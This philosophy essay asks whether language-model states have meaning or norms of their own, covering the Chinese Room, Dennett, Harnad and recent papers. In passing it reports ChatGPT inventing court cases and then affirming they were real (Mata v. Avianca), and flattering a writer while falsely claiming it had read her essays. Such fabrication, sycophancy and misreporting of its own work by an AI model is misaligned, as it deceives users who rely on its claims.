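# Whether an artificial system's states can be intrinsically normative, or only produce meaningful output

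## The question and the terms it needs

In philosophy, normativity concerns standards of what is correct or incorrect and what someone ought to do. Beliefs, unlike pebbles, fall under a standard because they can be true or false. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify. They produce sentences that readers can understand and check against the facts, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether any standard of correctness belongs to the models themselves or whether every standard comes from the people who build them and read their output. The disagreement has roots in older work on intentionality, or aboutness. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything.

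Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and it answers "Barcelona". The answer is false, because the capital is Madrid. It is much less clear that the chatbot has made a mistake in the way a pupil would.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, took apart, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. From the last vector the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability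 of a whole answer is therefore a product of steps:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Models usually pick their output partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A model that gives "Madrid" a probability of 97 percent and "Barcelona" 2 percent will sometimes print "Barcelona".

The probabilities come from training, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes in stages. In pre-training, an optimiser runs the model over a large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3) and adjusts its parameters to lower the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens). That number is near zero when the model gave almost all the probability to the token that came next, and large when it gave very little. The formula doesn't include whether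 the text is true, so a web page that puts the Spanish government in Barcelona changes the parameters in the same way as an accurate one, though accurate pages are presumably far more common.

Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are questions paired with expert answers; one of Zeng and colleagues' examples asks for the capital of the US and supplies "Washington, DC". In preference training, which comes next, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns to score answers so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Further training then shifts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater who knows some geography will mark "Barcelona"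 down, so human knowledge of what is true does reach the system at this stage, but in the form of a score for what raters prefer.

The Spanish example is deliberately easy so that the facts are not in doubt. Leading models now seldom get a European capital wrong, but they still produce plausible falsehoods on harder questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to training and grading methods that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

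### Three questions about one wrong answer

People often confuse three questions whose answers can differ: whether the sentence means anything, whether any state of the system is about Spain independently of a reader, and whether the standard "say what is true" binds the system.

A printed map of Spain that marks Barcelona as the capital is meaningful and wrong. But the map is about Spain only because mapmakers and readers treat its lines as representing Spain, and no standard applies to the paper itself.

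Suppose a user types 8 + 5 on a calculator whose worn 8 key registers twice, and the display shows 93. That is the wrong answer to the user's sum but the right answer to 88 + 5, which the circuit received. Nothing in the calculator detects a discrepancy, and to say which sum it was "really" doing, one has to consult the user's purpose or the designer's manual.

The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and switches the heating on and off. Some philosophers would say the bend is about the temperature in a rudimentary sense, even though nobody reads it. The thermostat also corrects the room's temperature when it differs from the setting, but the householder chose that setting, and the thermostat doesn't correct its own errors. If the strip warps and reads three degrees too high, the thermostat will keep the room three degrees too cold. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied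 agents* (2025) calls the thermostat's regulation "extrinsic" and compares it with an organism's regulation of its own body temperature, which it calls "intrinsic".

For a person who believes that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, all three answers are normally yes. Her sentence is meaningful, her belief is about Spain whether or not anyone asks her, and she will take back what she said when she sees an atlas. The answers can differ even for people. Someone who knows no Hungarian but reads a Hungarian sentence aloud from a card produces a meaningful sentence without meaning anything by it (John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment starts from a similar situation).

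Most parties to the debate grant that the chatbot's sentence has output meaning, which is the meaning a sentence has in a public language whether or not its producer means anything by it. They disagree much more about whether any state inside the chatbot is about Spain, and there is now evidence on what such states do. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt that contained five worked examples and ended with the word "France", which the model completes with "Paris". In the vector at the token for France, they removed the part that pointed towards "France" and added twice as much pointing towards "Japan". Across 100 pairs of countries, the best version of this edit made the model name the new country's capital 73 percent of the time, while random edits of the same size never did. Replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the new country worked 99 percent of the time.

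When asked for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city, Gemma missed 42 of 97 questions, mostly by stopping at the state or country, as when it answered "Switzerland" for Zurich. So something in the model plays the role of the country on the way to the capital, without a reader interpreting it. The edits cannot answer the philosophical question of whether playing that role is enough to make it about the country.

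### Derived meaning and own content

A mark or state has derived meaning when it has that meaning only because someone interprets or uses it that way. On the usual view, the written sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because people with beliefs about him use those marks to communicate. A system has own content when its state is about something independently of any interpreter. Other authors use "original intentionality" or "intrinsic meaning" for roughly the same idea. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) defines original intentionality as aboutness that cannot be explained in terms of other things that have aboutness.

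Decades before ChatGPT, Haugeland described a similar system, an encyclopedia stored in a computer with its index turned into a question-answering program. Naive users may feel that they are communicating with someone, but the system is still a tool, and its answers get their subject matter from our use of them. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme that is not really an argument.

When a machine's states have only derived meaning, what counts as an error depends on what its owners want from it. In Dennett's example, a soft-drink machine built in the United States enters a state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. A worthless slug sometimes puts it into Q as well, and we call that a mistake. Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 came from American mints and had the same weight and thickness as US quarters, so the machine would work as before if it were shipped there. But a US quarter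 would then count as the slug, even though no part of the machine had changed.

Most philosophers will accept this about vending machines. Dennett says the same about people. In his view, a shopping list held in memory has exactly the same status as one on paper, and there is no more original kind of meaning than that. He counts Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Burge and Kripke as opponents, who hold that what a person's thought means is a fact that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. If Dennett is right, a lack of original meaning cannot distinguish the chatbot from its user, because the user lacks it too. But the shopping list does not prove his case. A written list guides no one until someone reads it, whereas a remembered list guides its owner around the shop without a second person to interpret it, and his opponents can say that this is the difference they mean.

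A correctness condition is what must be the case for a state or sentence to be true or accurate. The chatbot's sentence is true if and only if Barcelona is the capital of Spain. If Spain moved its capital there, the sentence would become true without any change to the model. Misrepresentation occurs when a state is about something but represents it inaccurately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers think that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. On this view, a state is the belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that are not sunny.

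A false sentence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the system itself misrepresents something. "Barcelona" fails its correctness condition in English, and would also fail it if a parrot said it. For the system itself to misrepresent Spain, it needs content of its own. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) contrasts a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room, which is malfunctioning, with a person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard, who is mistaken. Keshet classes language models with the thermometer.

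### What "intrinsic" can mean

Much of the disagreement over "intrinsic" meaning comes from three different uses of the word. It can mean independent of interpreters, independent of everything outside the system, or holding for the system itself, so that the content or standard makes a difference from the system's own standpoint. Keshet's definition of intrinsic intentionality combines the first and third, requiring both aboutness that needs no outside interpretation and a state that has meaning for the subject. These requirements are separate, since a tree's rings track its age whether or not anyone counts them, but presumably mean nothing to the tree.

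Requiring intrinsic states to be independent of everything outside the system is too strict, because human thought would often fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes the standard cases. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth in 1750, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Two people who are alike on the inside, one on each planet, refer to different substances when they say "water". In Tyler Burge's case, Jane believes she has arthritis in her thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. If she had grown up among people who also used the word for thigh ailments, the same inner state would have gone with a different, true belief. Donald Davidson imagined lightning creating an exact copy of him in a swamp, and held that the copy would have no thoughts at all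 because it lacked the right history.

Not everyone accepts these verdicts. In a 2009 survey, 51 percent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, the view that the content of some thoughts depends on the thinker's surroundings, while 20 percent favoured internalism. Some critics hold that thoughts also have a "narrow" content, which an exact duplicate of the thinker would share. But the Spanish example involves a proper name, and the case for outside factors is strong for names. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers partly through the causal history that links its users to its bearer. A woman's thought about Madrid is about Madrid because she, or someone she learned the name from, has some connection to that city.

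A language model's dependence on its training therefore does not by itself make its content derived, since the pupil also learned "Madrid" from other people. The content would be derived if it depended on people continuing to interpret the system in a certain way, but showing that it does requires a separate argument.

### Standards of one's own, and standards with a hold

An intrinsic norm is a standard of success or failure that comes from the system itself, not from its users or designers. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) illustrates the difference with an oak and a bed. Growing and taking in nutrients are ends an oak has because it is an oak, while a bed is for sleeping on because its makers and users want it to be. The paper puts the reward functions of AI systems in the same category as the bed's purpose.

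A norm is binding on a system when the system treats breaking it as a failure to be put right. A binding norm need not arise from the system itself. A child who goes back to fix a misspelled word is under a binding norm, though the standard comes from the dictionary more than from her. A norm can also arise within a living system without being binding. A failing heart may fall short of a standard that arises from the living body, but a heart does not treat anything as a failure. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar distinction: they ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and then whether the criteria are its own or imposed. In their view, language models fail on both counts because they cannot judge their outputs without an external signal.

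Falsity alone does not establish a binding norm either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) reports that some philosophers think correctness conditions merely sort sentences into true and false, without implying any "ought". If a teacher writing a quiz asked the chatbot for a tempting wrong answer, "Barcelona" would be false but would be what the teacher asked for.

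Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, compares a courtroom recording with a witness. Both may produce the same accurate sentence, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth and can break it. Her example of a system that resembles the recording is ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American lawsuit in which lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said yes. This exchange is good evidence that one early system had no working check on its own claims, but much weaker evidence for Sarma's conclusion that no system trained this way could be governed by norms. *Artificial Persons* (2026), by contrast, credits the leading models with considerable normative competence, including the ability to govern their behaviour by long constitutional documents, but allows that this may not yet amount to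 the full capacity that moral agents have.

There are five main proposals for where a system's own norms might come from. The first is function. Selection or training shaped a state to do a certain job, its proper function, and the state can go wrong by failing to do it. The second is self-maintenance, since a living thing has to keep itself going and its interactions with the world can help or harm it. The third holds that nothing can be right or wrong for a system unless the system is conscious. The fourth locates norms in social practice, in the ways a community corrects its members and holds them to their commitments. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes from such a view that people assess a model's outputs but the model takes on no commitments. The fifth is self-binding, which holds that a norm becomes a system's own when the system holds its judgments and actions to that norm.

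## Whether text can have meaning when its producer means nothing by it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's answer lacks even output meaning. If they are right, the answer "Barcelona" is neither true nor false. They reason that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

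What a sentence means can differ from what its speaker means by it. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green, 2025) gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. Since Paul Grice's work in the 1950s, many have nonetheless thought that sentences ultimately get their meaning from speakers' intentions. That could be true of how a language began without being true of every later use of it, and the dispute over chatbots is about the later uses.

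### Bats, glasses and boots

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She could be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and normally it depends on which she has in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye change the case to show that her listeners don't decide it. Sita sees something in the window, mistakes it for an animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that, and on that reading her words are true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention outweighs the reading her listeners find obvious.

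Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will picture Maya in her own glasses. But if Sita has poor eyesight and can see that far only with her red glasses on, "she" could easily be Sita, and with other background stories either woman could be wearing the other's glasses. A person who says this has one of these scenes in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if a model prints it with nothing in mind, there is no fact about what it said, and the output is strictly meaningless.

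Many sentences contain no pronouns or obvious double meanings, so the argument needs another step to cover them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about a car's luggage space in Britain, and Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the meaning of every word depends on the speaker in this way, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and only arbitrary conventions tie them to one meaning rather than another. To speak English, and not some other language with the same words, a speaker must somehow latch on to the English conventions, though she needn't do so deliberately. Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and what she says depends on which of them led her to speak.

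This step is weaker than the cases that lead up to it. The "boot" case shows that a speaker's intention can determine which of two conventions applies when people are using both, but not that no convention applies until somebody chooses one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that Sita can't use "boot" for the luggage space among Canadians in Toronto, because they would have no way of recognising what she intended. So the audience already partly determines which convention applies. The infinitely many other languages also aren't alternatives to English in the way that British English is to Canadian English, since nobody speaks them.

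### Whether a model has anything like an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a model has no intentions about meaning, even implicit ones. Software cuts text into tokens, which are frequent strings such as "ee" and "ea" that often aren't units of meaning. Engineers have applied the same architecture to images, brain scans and proteins, and nothing in the arithmetic determines whether its vectors stand for words or amino acids. Training adjusts the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about which tokens go together. They also argue that when Sita hesitates over how to give directions to New York University, she is choosing among ways to say the same thing, whereas a model that could print either "Madrid" or "Barcelona" is picking by chance between answers that contradict each other.

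Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make a mistake about how these models work. They say that the letters b-a-t get the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so no internal state could distinguish the two meanings. But the vector is the same only at the start, before it passes through the model's layers. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite studies of BERT, an earlier Google model, as strong evidence that language models encode the different senses of a word. The experiment that swapped countries inside Gemma is also hard to reconcile with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's statement that a model has no memories about places.

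One objection is that vectors, like marks, have infinitely many possible interpretations, but so do patterns of firing neurons. The blogger anotherpanacea makes a related point in *Denotation Without Answerability*, which is that people have intentions even though no part of the story about neurons mentions them. This rebuts a bad argument against models having intentions, but it isn't a good reason to think they have them.

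Stone and Stojnić doubt that language models mean anything by the text they produce. Preference training rewards whole texts that raters like, and a model could score well by opening with a flattering "Yes" whatever claim followed. Nothing in the method makes the model aim to convey a particular claim.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). Stone and Stojnić describe the book as arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires, and that philosophers should remove features that belong only to humans from their theories of mind and language. People constantly explain what chatbots do by attributing beliefs to them, and Cappelen and Dever think these explanations work too well to dismiss.

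An ambiguous output can test this reply and the others. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for any sentence containing the word "bat", and it answers, "A bat is stuck in the window." If ChatGPT has intentions, they could settle which kind of bat it is, just as Sita's do. But Stone and Stojnić object that the book doesn't say what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would consist in, and without that nobody can find out which kind of bat ChatGPT meant, or whether it meant either.

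### Reference borrowed from a community

Most replies deny that each use of a word needs an intention of the kind Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, and make no claim about the model's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two identical strings. Ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' pattern is meaningless, but Luke's message makes a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Yet Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, having read only one sentence about him, which was false. His word refers to Peano because of its history in the community he picked it up from.

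A language model that learned from the same sentence also acquired a word with a history, not just a shape. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. They have no decisive argument that it does, but they note that it converses in ordinary ways and find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing. They say that if membership requires an intention, it can only be a very slight one, to talk as the community talks. On this account, "Barcelona" refers to Barcelona and the answer about Spain is false.

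The account does less well with "bat", since the community uses the word for both an animal and a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a general intention to talk as others do doesn't determine which one the word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, and that much of its reference may therefore be indeterminate. They add that human reference is plausibly indeterminate too, to a lesser extent.

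Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), explains how the borrowing might work. For Kripke, a chain of speakers links a name to its bearer, and each new speaker must intend to keep the reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch argues that design can replace this intention, because developers build a model to go on using names as its training texts use them, and the model can't decide to give a name a new bearer.

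Green argues that models don't use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models build vectors from statistics, which is not obviously how children learn to speak, and a model without senses can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Green also notes that a theory about names and words for kinds of thing doesn't cover "and", "every" or "might". In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, whatever the mechanism, and that people often use names for things they could never recognise. This answers the points about learning and perception, but not the one about words like "and".

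Green's own proposal covers every kind of word. He borrows J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. Someone who knows only that the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" consists of a noun and a verb can utter it, and it will still mean that the dog barks. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so their words keep their usual meanings.

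Koch answers that phatic acts need intentions as well. If a competent speaker coughs and the noise sounds just like "go", she hasn't said "go", because she didn't intend to. But the example doesn't clearly favour Koch. The cough didn't come from the speaker's knowledge of grammar either, so Green can also say it wasn't a word.

Green's treatment of ambiguity exposes a gap in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. He says that if a model has learned "Aristotle" from texts about the philosopher and from texts about the shipping magnate, the name is ambiguous in its output. A mention of Jackie Onassis will sometimes settle which man is meant, and sometimes nothing will. The bat sentence would then be undecided between two definite meanings, unlike the ants' pattern, which has none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore move too quickly from "no fact settles which of these it means" to "it means nothing".

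Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, draws on two older theories. Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who can meet or recognise the thing named and so add information about it, and consumers, who get that information from others. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are only ever consumers, so they depend on people but use names as fully as any other consumer does. He also applies Ruth Millikan's view that a word gets its meaning from the function that has kept people reproducing it.

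Grindrod's version of Evans's theory is weakest on ambiguity, as he more or less admits. Evans kept speakers' intentions in the theory mainly to deal with signs that have several meanings, and Grindrod removes those intentions. He mentions a possible replacement, Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can fix what an earlier word referred to. If the chatbot went on to write "It must have flown in at dusk", the word "bat" would turn out to have referred to an animal. But if the user ends the chat before then, nothing has fixed what the word referred to.

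### Reference from designers and from causes

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that chatbots produce true and false sentences but denies that they inherit reference through Koch's chains. He argues that training treats people's posts purely as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count the "and"s in books by Kant and Ayer without caring what either thought. He relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence. He thinks the outputs have meaning because the designers built the system to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions either, but it displays a truth when it works as its makers intended. By the same reasoning, an exact copy of ChatGPT that came about by accident would not produce truths.

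On this account the meaning is derived. Wheeler's best example is a bank that sends an automatic message to "Samuel" at an address shared by a father and son, both named Samuel. The message is about one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of him. But the bank has a record that identifies which Samuel the message is for. As Stone and Stojnić object, chatbots generally have no such record to put into words, and no designer decided what a phrase like "those pieces" should refer to in a given chat. A designer's general wish for true and relevant answers favours reading "bat" as the animal if the user has just asked which mammals can fly, but it gives no reason to prefer either reading when "bat" appears in an example sentence.

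In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object using the example of the name "Muhammad". On this theory, if most of what a model has learned under that name comes from a famous boxer, a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer. The objection again wrongly assumes that a model has a single vector for the name in every context. Still, it shows that the theory must identify causes for particular uses of a word, not just for the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also note that effects don't in general represent their causes, so the theory must explain why this effect does.

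Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most interesting argument bears on all the accounts that rely on history. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. The community's texts show exactly the same statistical patterns as English texts, so a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that what the words mean makes no difference to the model. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this, because different histories would give the same words different references, as on Twin Earth, and the second model would be producing English*. The argument does show that the difference between the two meanings lies outside the model, as a defender of output meaning would expect.

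### Meaning as "a low bar"

Stone and Stojnić think that philosophers' mistake about chatbots began as a mistake about people, so no special theory of meaning is necessary for machines. Suppose someone in a trivia contest wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, although she did not intend to say "rats". Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instruction.

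They look to the process that selects a word instead of the speaker's intention. According to standard models in psychology, a thought activates several related entries in a speaker's mental dictionary, and the most active one determines what she utters. The word she has produced is the one that entry represents, even if it was the wrong word, and it has its conventional meaning. This explains the slip about rats, which a theory based on intentions handles badly. It also explains why Sita said something false about the object in the window, since the entry for the animal was the most active. The case that looked like the best evidence for speaker intentions therefore doesn't decide between the two theories.

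They argue that language models have similar entries. Early in training, the vectors for "racket" differ only by small random amounts. Training pushes some of them towards predicting "tennis" and "serve", and others towards "din" and "banging", until the two senses have separate vectors. Researchers could then examine the vectors to investigate which kind of bat a chatbot's sentence is about. This is an advantage over the other replies, but the vectors may not always provide an answer. In "A bat is stuck in the window", the model prints "bat" before any of the words that might favour one sense, and the vectors quite possibly don't favour either sense by then.

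Pronouns are harder. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of the language settle what a pronoun refers to, citing the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as though "her" had to mean Reagan, even though Thatcher would make sense. The parallel between the clauses seems to make the pronoun refer to the object of the first, whatever the speaker intended. In the red glasses example, a reader who takes the second sentence to explain how Sita could see so far will think Sita wears the glasses, and a reader who takes it to describe Maya will think Maya does. Something must settle which connection the text has, and Stone and Stojnić say much less about what that would be inside a chatbot than they do about single words.

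They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. They call meaning "a low bar" because, on their view, it requires only words with the right history, selected by the right sort of process, in text that is coherent as a conversation.

### Calling an answer false

Critics of chatbots have to treat the output as meaningful, just as admirers do. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "stunning" without having retrieved it, assured her that it was reading every word, and praised lines she had never written. Calling the assurance false requires taking it as a claim about reading. Calling the praise sycophantic, the usual word for answers that flatter users or echo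 their opinions, requires knowing what it says about her essay. And the lines count as invented quotations only if the output presents them as hers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers treat an artificial system's output as if a competent speaker of English had produced it, and so give it what they call ersatz meaning. This pretence can be useful. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and reads that a bat can is better off taking "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading is most likely to teach her something. On this view, a reader who comes to believe from such output that Barcelona is the capital of Spain has made a mistake, but nobody has told her anything false.

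The need to call outputs false therefore doesn't by itself refute the view that their meaning is a pretence, since people can judge claims right or wrong within a pretence. But that view also has to explain why readers of a chatbot's answer converge on the same reading for the same reasons as readers of an unsigned notice, and check it against the same facts. Stone and Stojnić worry that if this is only pretence, the meaning of a doctor's misdirected text will be pretence too. Given that worry and the gap in the argument from ambiguity to meaninglessness, the case that outputs have meaning looks considerably stronger than the case against it.

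### What a win for either side would show

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that words need intentions behind them to have meaning, but that alone would imply nothing about a language model's states. They also claim that models lack even an implicit grasp of what words mean. If true, this would count heavily against the models' states having content of their own, though some states might still have it. A dog can presumably see that there is food in its bowl without producing a sentence, and Gemma's state while it works out a country's capital could be about the country even if the word it outputs meant nothing.

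Showing that a model's outputs have meaning would establish even less about the model. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether a model itself refers to anything, and Stone and Stojnić set aside whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it prints that sentence. Grindrod goes further, holding that the outputs are meaningful but that pre-training gives a model no plausible claim to mental content. If they are right, a model that names Barcelona as the capital has produced a false English sentence, but a misprint in an atlas would be false in the same way. Cappelen and Dever (2025) are an exception, because they hold that ChatGPT can have beliefs and so could itself be mistaken about Spain. But they base that conclusion on claims about ChatGPT's mind, and the meaning of its sentences is not enough to establish it.

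## Whether processing symbols can give a system meaning of its own

A chatbot can produce a false English sentence about Spain even if nothing inside the chatbot is about Spain. John Searle argued more than forty years ago that running a program is never enough to give a machine states with content of their own.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by shape. They then pass him a third batch, with rules for choosing which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions about it, and the characters he hands back answers. The rules are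 so good that he seems to be a native speaker. He answers questions in English equally well, but he understands those questions.

Suppose the man in Searle's Chinese room is handed a question in Chinese asking for the capital of Spain, and a faulty rule makes him hand back the characters for Barcelona. His answer is false, but he isn't mistaken about what the capital is. If someone had asked him in English, he would have said "Madrid".

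Searle later reduced the argument to three premises, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "Derivation from Axioms":

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shape and order, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. A belief about Madrid is about Madrid.
3. Form does not suffice for content.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The Chinese room supports only the third premise, since the man has all the formal structure a program could give him and still understands no Chinese.

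Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to using computers to simulate thought, as meteorologists use them to simulate weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes functionalism as a broader target. Functionalism defines mental states by their causal roles, not by the neurons or transistors that play those roles.

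Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine. His argument also leaves open whether a computer's states could have content because of something besides its program, such as its history or its connections to the world. Most of the later debate is about what that something might be.

### The system and the robot

One reply is that the man is only a component, like a computer's processor, and that understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rules and the paper. His ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show that the system lacks understanding. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The system would then be "just part of him", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also thought it ridiculous that a man and some bits of paper could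 together understand what the man alone does not. He argued that if processing information were enough for a mind, the man's stomach might have one, because digestion can also be described as information processing.

The memorising answer assumes that no part of a person can understand what the person doesn't, which isn't obvious. A laptop can run software that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can crash while the laptop runs perfectly well, even though the console is nothing more than activity in the laptop. Similarly, the man can sincerely report that he knows no Chinese, but his report may not settle whether the process he is carrying out understands it. Defenders of the systems reply still haven't shown that anything in the room does understand Chinese. They also need to explain why the room is a better candidate for understanding than Searle's stomach.

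According to the robot reply, the room doesn't understand because it has no contact with the world. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would have causes and effects outside the language. Searle responded by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

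This again treats the man's ignorance as though it were the robot's. Searle's other response is better. He argues that anyone who appeals to cameras and limbs has conceded that symbol processing alone is not enough. That is a real concession for a defender of strong AI, but someone asking whether a chatbot's states are about Spain can accept it without giving anything up, and then ask which connections to the world would be enough.

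### Dennett's reply about people

Searle assumed that his own English had a meaning that did not come from anyone else. Daniel Dennett denied this in his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He gave the example of a soft-drink machine whose coin-detecting state changes its meaning when the owner moves the machine to Panama. He argued that human states get their meaning in much the same way, with natural selection in the owner's place.

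Dennett's main argument is a story about a robot. Suppose you want to live to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to put your body in a hibernation capsule. The capsule needs protection for four hundred years, so you build a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, so you design it to make its own plans. Its states would track power sources and threats, but on Searle's view they would have only derived meaning, because the robot exists to serve your purposes. Dennett then cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who describes living things as survival machines for their genes, and argues that if the robot's meaning is derived because of its origin, ours is derived too.

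The parallel is good, but it doesn't establish Dennett's conclusion. Derived meaning depends on an interpreter, and natural selection doesn't interpret anything. A state of a frog's brain can be about flies without anyone interpreting it. Someone who believes that some states have content of their own can therefore accept the whole evolutionary story as an account of where that content comes from.

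But if a mindless process of selection can produce states with content of their own, having makers does not by itself show that a robot's states lack such content. Searle therefore needs some other difference between brains and machines. He thought that intentionality probably depends on the brain's chemistry, as lactation and photosynthesis depend on theirs. But he didn't identify which features of the brain produce intentionality, so it is hard to tell whether a machine could have them.

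### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad shared Searle's doubts about pure symbol processing but thought engineers could supply what was missing. In *The symbol-grounding problem* (1990), he asked how symbols that a system handles only by their shapes could have a meaning that doesn't depend on the meanings in people's heads. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. A learner with no language would look up the characters for Madrid, find those for "capital" and "Spain", look those up and find more characters, a process Harnad called a merry-go-round.

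Grounding is the connection between a representation and what it is about in the world. Harnad proposed to ground symbols with a hybrid of a neural network and a symbol system. Iconic representations preserve the sensory patterns that objects produce, which lets the system judge whether two things look alike. Categorical representations keep only the shared features that distinguish, for example, horses from other animals. A neural network learns these features, and the system attaches the name "horse" to the result. The system can then combine names to form new categories. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it saw. Most words could therefore be grounded through other words, as long as some were grounded directly.

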